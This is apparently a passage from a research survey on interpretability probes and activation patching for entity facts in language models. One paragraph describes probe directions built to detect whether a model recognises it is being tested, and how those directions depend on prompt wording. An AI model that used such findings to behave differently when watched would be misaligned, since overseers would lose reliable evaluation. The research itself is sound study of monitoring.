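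$$W(h_i + \delta) + (b - W\delta) = Wh_i + b$$

The score stays the same even though every vector has moved. But the random tokens were drawn separately for each name, so each name gets its own shift $\delta_i$, and no single constant can cancel all the errors $W\delta_i$. The drop could come from the variety of the random tokens rather than their lack of meaning. Putting the same ten random tokens before every name would distinguish the two explanations.

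Later work on entities has mostly used a single prompt. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) repeats the place probes on many models with a list of 39,504 names, always in the question "Where is X in the world?". Only the words before the name, "Where is", can affect the vectors at the name. Without a second prompt, the results cannot show how much those two words matter.

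In their experiments on invented facts, Jang and colleagues put the same 30 unrelated tokens before every request. This did not change which forms of request worked. The words just before the answer mattered much more. Across sixteen forms of request, accuracy was 0.02 when only the last word matched the model's training sentences and 0.97 when the last four did. These scores measure only the model's answers, so the vectors at the names may still have changed.

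Some neurons seem to respond to a name the same way regardless of the words before it. But Yona and colleagues selected their entity cells for this property, so those cells don't show how much the rest of the vector changes with context.

### A year before the name

Some facts, such as the club a footballer plays for, depend on the context, while others, such as the Eiffel Tower's coordinates, do not. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", preceded by five completed examples about other people and years. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and kept only cases in which a model was right for at least two years that had different answers.

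The researchers ran each prompt twice with only the year changed, then copied the vector at the last token of the name from one run into the other. For example, copying Ronaldo's vector from the 2010 run into the 2020 run raises the score for Real Madrid, his club in 2010, lowers the score for Juventus, his club in 2020, and barely changes the scores for his clubs in other years. This happened in all four models, most strongly in the middle layers. The name is identical in both runs, so the year must have changed its vector in a way that later layers use.

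Niwa and colleagues tested whether the vector had only encoded "the year is 2010", which would be the same for every person. They estimated a shared shift for each year from other names and applied it instead. This recovered at most about a quarter of the effect, so most of the change was specific to the person.

Some of the information about the year bypasses the name. The last token of the prompt can also attend to the year directly, mostly from the middle layers onward. Niwa and colleagues measured both routes by blocking attention to the year from all later positions except the ones they chose. For each setting they recorded the gain $G$, which is how much access to the year raised the score of the right answer over that of another year's answer. The two separate gains nearly added up to the gain with both routes open:

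$$G_{\text{name}} + G_{\text{last token}} \approx G_{\text{both}}$$

The sum was within 5% in three models and 7% too low in the fourth. The name accounted for 64% to 75% of the sum for the political office a person held and 20% to 46% for a sports team.

These results are compatible with Gurnee and Tegmark's, because a request for coordinates does not change which place is meant, while a year can change which employer or office is correct. A probe trained on bare names could therefore read one employer from a name alone and another from the same name after "In 2010", and both could be right. Niwa and colleagues used no probes, so they did not measure how well a probe could read the right answer at the name. They also chose facts that change over time, which the year is most likely to affect.

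Word order also affects measurements at the end of the prompt. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) finds, as Geva and colleagues did, that the relation, such as "capital of", takes effect there before the entity does, and reports a gap of 10 to 16 tested layers. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), this gap was clear when the name came first, as in "Given X, the capital of this one is", and smaller when the relation came first, as in "Tell me that the capital of X is".

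### A baseline at the word itself

When a probe succeeds at the end of a question, the model may have stored the property with the word or worked it out because of the question. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these two possibilities. The experiment concerns the spelling of ordinary English words, but the same design could also be used for facts about entities.

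They tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For a word such as "cat", they trained probes on vectors from three places:

1. The tokens of the word in a sentence that asks nothing, 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' This is the word-position baseline.
2. The last token of the same sentence.
3. The last token of a question such as 'The last letter of the word "cat" is', where the model is about to answer.

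No word appeared in both the training and the test set. Acharya and colleagues also calculated a floor, the best accuracy they could reach from simple features of the word, such as its length or set of letters. The table shows how far the probes' accuracy exceeded this floor, averaged over the 16 models, when the prompts contained no worked examples. The baseline uses the word's last token or the average of its tokens, whichever did better.

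| Property | At the word, no question | End of the neutral sentence | End of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter | 0.508 | 0.436 | 0.537 |
| Last letter | 0.314 | 0.115 | 0.356 |
| Most frequent letter | 0.165 | 0.084 | 0.283 |
| Number of letters | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.193 |

Much of what the probes found at the word was already in its embeddings, before any layer had run. The share was 73% for the last letter, 82% for the most frequent letter and 53% to 56% for the first letter. But the number of letters was hardly readable at the word and became readable only at the end of the question.

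Probe scores rose reliably with model size at the end of the question, but not at the word. In Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter was less readable at the end of the question than at the word (0.257 against 0.307 above the floor). In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it was more readable at the end of the question (0.434 against 0.344). For the four properties that depended most on the question, the advantage of asking grew with model size in the second half of the layers but showed no such trend in the first quarter.

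In a further control, Acharya and colleagues probed for a word's last letter while the prompt asked about another property of the word, such as its length. About 70% of the gain from asking appeared only when the prompt asked for the last letter, and asking about another property accounted for 8%. For the most frequent letter, the figures were 40% and 38%, so almost any question about spelling helped there.

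The late signal may come from new computation, from combining information across the word's tokens, or from rewriting existing information in a form that a linear probe reads more easily. Acharya and colleagues did not change any activations, so they cannot tell these apart. Their split also allowed shortcuts, because two different words can end in the same token, and a probe could learn that token's last letter from one word and apply it to the other.

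### Putting the question first

In 'The last letter of the word "cat" is', part of the question comes before the word and could change its vectors. In all 16 models, the last letter was more readable at the word in this prompt than in the neutral sentence, by an average of 0.062. The model seems to prepare the answer at the word once it has processed the question.

Acharya and colleagues then ran a test with criteria they had set in advance. They added the prompt 'In the word "cat", the last letter is', where the question comes too late to affect how the model processes the word. Any difference between this prompt and the neutral sentence must come from changing "The word" to "In the word", which contains no question. The table shows the change in accuracy at the word's last token.

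| Property | "In the word" compared with "The word" | Question first compared with "In the word" | Models in which question first did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter | +0.041 | +0.021 | 11 of 16 |
| Most frequent letter | +0.020 | +0.019 | 15 of 16 |
| First letter | −0.014 | +0.007 | 11 of 16 |
| Number of letters | +0.063 | +0.089 | 16 of 16 |

For the last letter, the meaningless change of prefix accounts for about two-thirds of the original 0.062. Acharya and colleagues conclude that a question placed first changes the word's encoding no more than an arbitrary prefix does. This conclusion is fair for the last letter and the most frequent letter, the two properties they had based their criteria on. The number of letters may be an exception, because the question added 0.089 to a prefix effect of 0.063, and did so in every model.

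One alternative prefix gives only a rough idea of how much the effects of arbitrary prefixes vary. The two prompts also put different amounts of text before the word. A stronger test would use many unrelated prefixes of the same length as the question and check whether the question's effect falls outside the range of theirs.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, used more varied prompts. They put 20 task instructions and five strings of random words around texts, then probed for properties such as sentiment and topic in BERT, RoBERTa (a similar model) and GPT-2. Relevant instructions did not consistently help the probe more than irrelevant ones or random words. On two of the datasets, every prompt made GPT-2's vectors less useful to the probe. However, most of their vectors were averages over the whole input, so the prompt's tokens could dilute the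 text's. This would not happen if the probe used only the vector at a single name.

### The same design for an entity fact

To adapt the word-position baseline, a researcher could train a probe for cities on other landmarks and read the Eiffel Tower in four ways:

| Input | Position | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "The name Eiffel Tower appears in this sentence" | "Tower" | The city is readable without a request |
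| "The city of the Eiffel Tower is" | "Tower" | The city is readable at the name after a request |
| "The city of the Eiffel Tower is" | "is" | The city is readable where the model answers |
| "The architect of the Eiffel Tower is" | "is" | The city is readable even when the prompt asks for something else |

Comparing the first two rows would measure how asking the question affects the model's representation of the name, provided that unrelated prefixes are also tested to show how much any change of wording matters. A high score in the third row alone would not be surprising, because a model about to write "Paris" needs a vector at "is" that favours "Paris", and the probe may just be detecting the coming answer.

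The embedding would probably contribute less to facts about places than to spelling. Barenholtz's probes on the last token's embedding scored below Garg's floor, which is based on the spelling of the full name, so the embedding adds nothing above that floor. For the last letter of a word, nearly three-quarters of the signal above the floor was in the embedding.

### Noise and replacement names

Causal tracing also alters the model's input, because Meng and colleagues add noise to the name's embeddings. A model never receives such embeddings in training, so the noise may itself disturb the process under study. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares adding noise with substituting a similar name that has the same number of tokens, such as replacing "the Eiffel Tower" with "the Colosseum".

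They built 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL and restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, at the last token of the name. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, as in the original work, but the peak was much less distinct with replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the highest value was two to five times larger with noise than with replacement.

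Some of this gap may come from how one measures the effect. One of Zhang and Nanda's two measures uses the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, $LD = z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}}$, and asks what share of the lost difference returns:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{restored}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

On clean prompts, $LD$ averages 6.85. With the Colosseum in the prompt, Rome leads by the same margin, so $LD$ averages −6.85 and the denominator is 13.7. If noise brought the average $LD$ to zero, the denominator would be only 6.85. Restored MLP outputs that add 2 to $LD$ would then score $2/13.7 = 0.15$ with replacement and $2/6.85 = 0.29$ with noise. The difference in denominators could therefore explain a twofold gap between the scores, but not a fivefold one.

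Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. They tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and on normal sentences they give it 58% of their attention. Adding noise to the second "John" made these heads split their attention almost evenly, with 26% on Mary and 21% on John. Replacing that "John" with "Mary" reversed the roles of the names but left the heads working as usual. Restoring the earlier heads that influence them brought back the full score difference after the replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

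For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did, so noise does not always exaggerate a peak.

The measure also affects which part of a name seems important. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last token of the name by the total for its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Measured by the answer's probability | Measured by the score difference |
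|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Three of the four combinations favoured the last token, one of them only slightly. In the fourth, which used noise and the score difference, the middle tokens had the larger total effect. The usual choice of the last entity token therefore depends partly on how researchers measured its importance. Restoring several layers at once produced a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time, whereas single layers showed only a weak peak.

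Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever a suitable name exists. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) adds that the model can still answer correctly when the noise is only slightly weaker than the original level, and that few researchers still used noise. Replacement is now common in other areas too, for example in *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), which studies transformers that produce mathematical formulas. However, replacement can detect only what differs between the two names, so replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Louvre, which is also in Paris, would reveal nothing about how the model recalls the city.

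### Probes and the wording of prompts

A probe trained with one wording may work less well with another. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), probes identified how two words are related from activations in Llama 3.1. When the words appeared in two formats not used in training, the information was still present, but the probes read it less reliably. Mean accuracy fell by 25% and 17%, while peak accuracy remained largely stable.

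The direction that a probe finds can also depend on the prompt. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined directions meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers build these directions by subtracting the average activation on prompts that sound like ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and put all 36 pairs around the same tasks. Directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions built from different pairs of wordings had a similarity of only 0.37.

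The wording even changed whether scores rose or fell with model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, scores rose with size for 21 of the 36 pairs of wordings and fell for the other 15. Adding more test items would barely have helped, because the models' ranking depended on the wording. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison needs about nine pairs of wordings, even if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

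Researchers have found similar effects for directions that separate true statements from false ones. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared these directions with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. The two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and closer in the middle layers, but never the same. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that sentences irrelevant to a statement's truth often shifted the probe's output. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end. This happened mainly to information about the topics under discussion, while the representation of generic information generally stayed the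 same.

None of these directions encodes an attribute of a named entity, and a probe for cities is trained on thousands of labelled places rather than on a contrast between two kinds of prompt, so the similarity of 0.37 may not apply to such a probe. To measure how much a probe for entity facts depends on its prompt, one could train one probe on bare place names and another on the same names after a question, then test each on the other's vectors.
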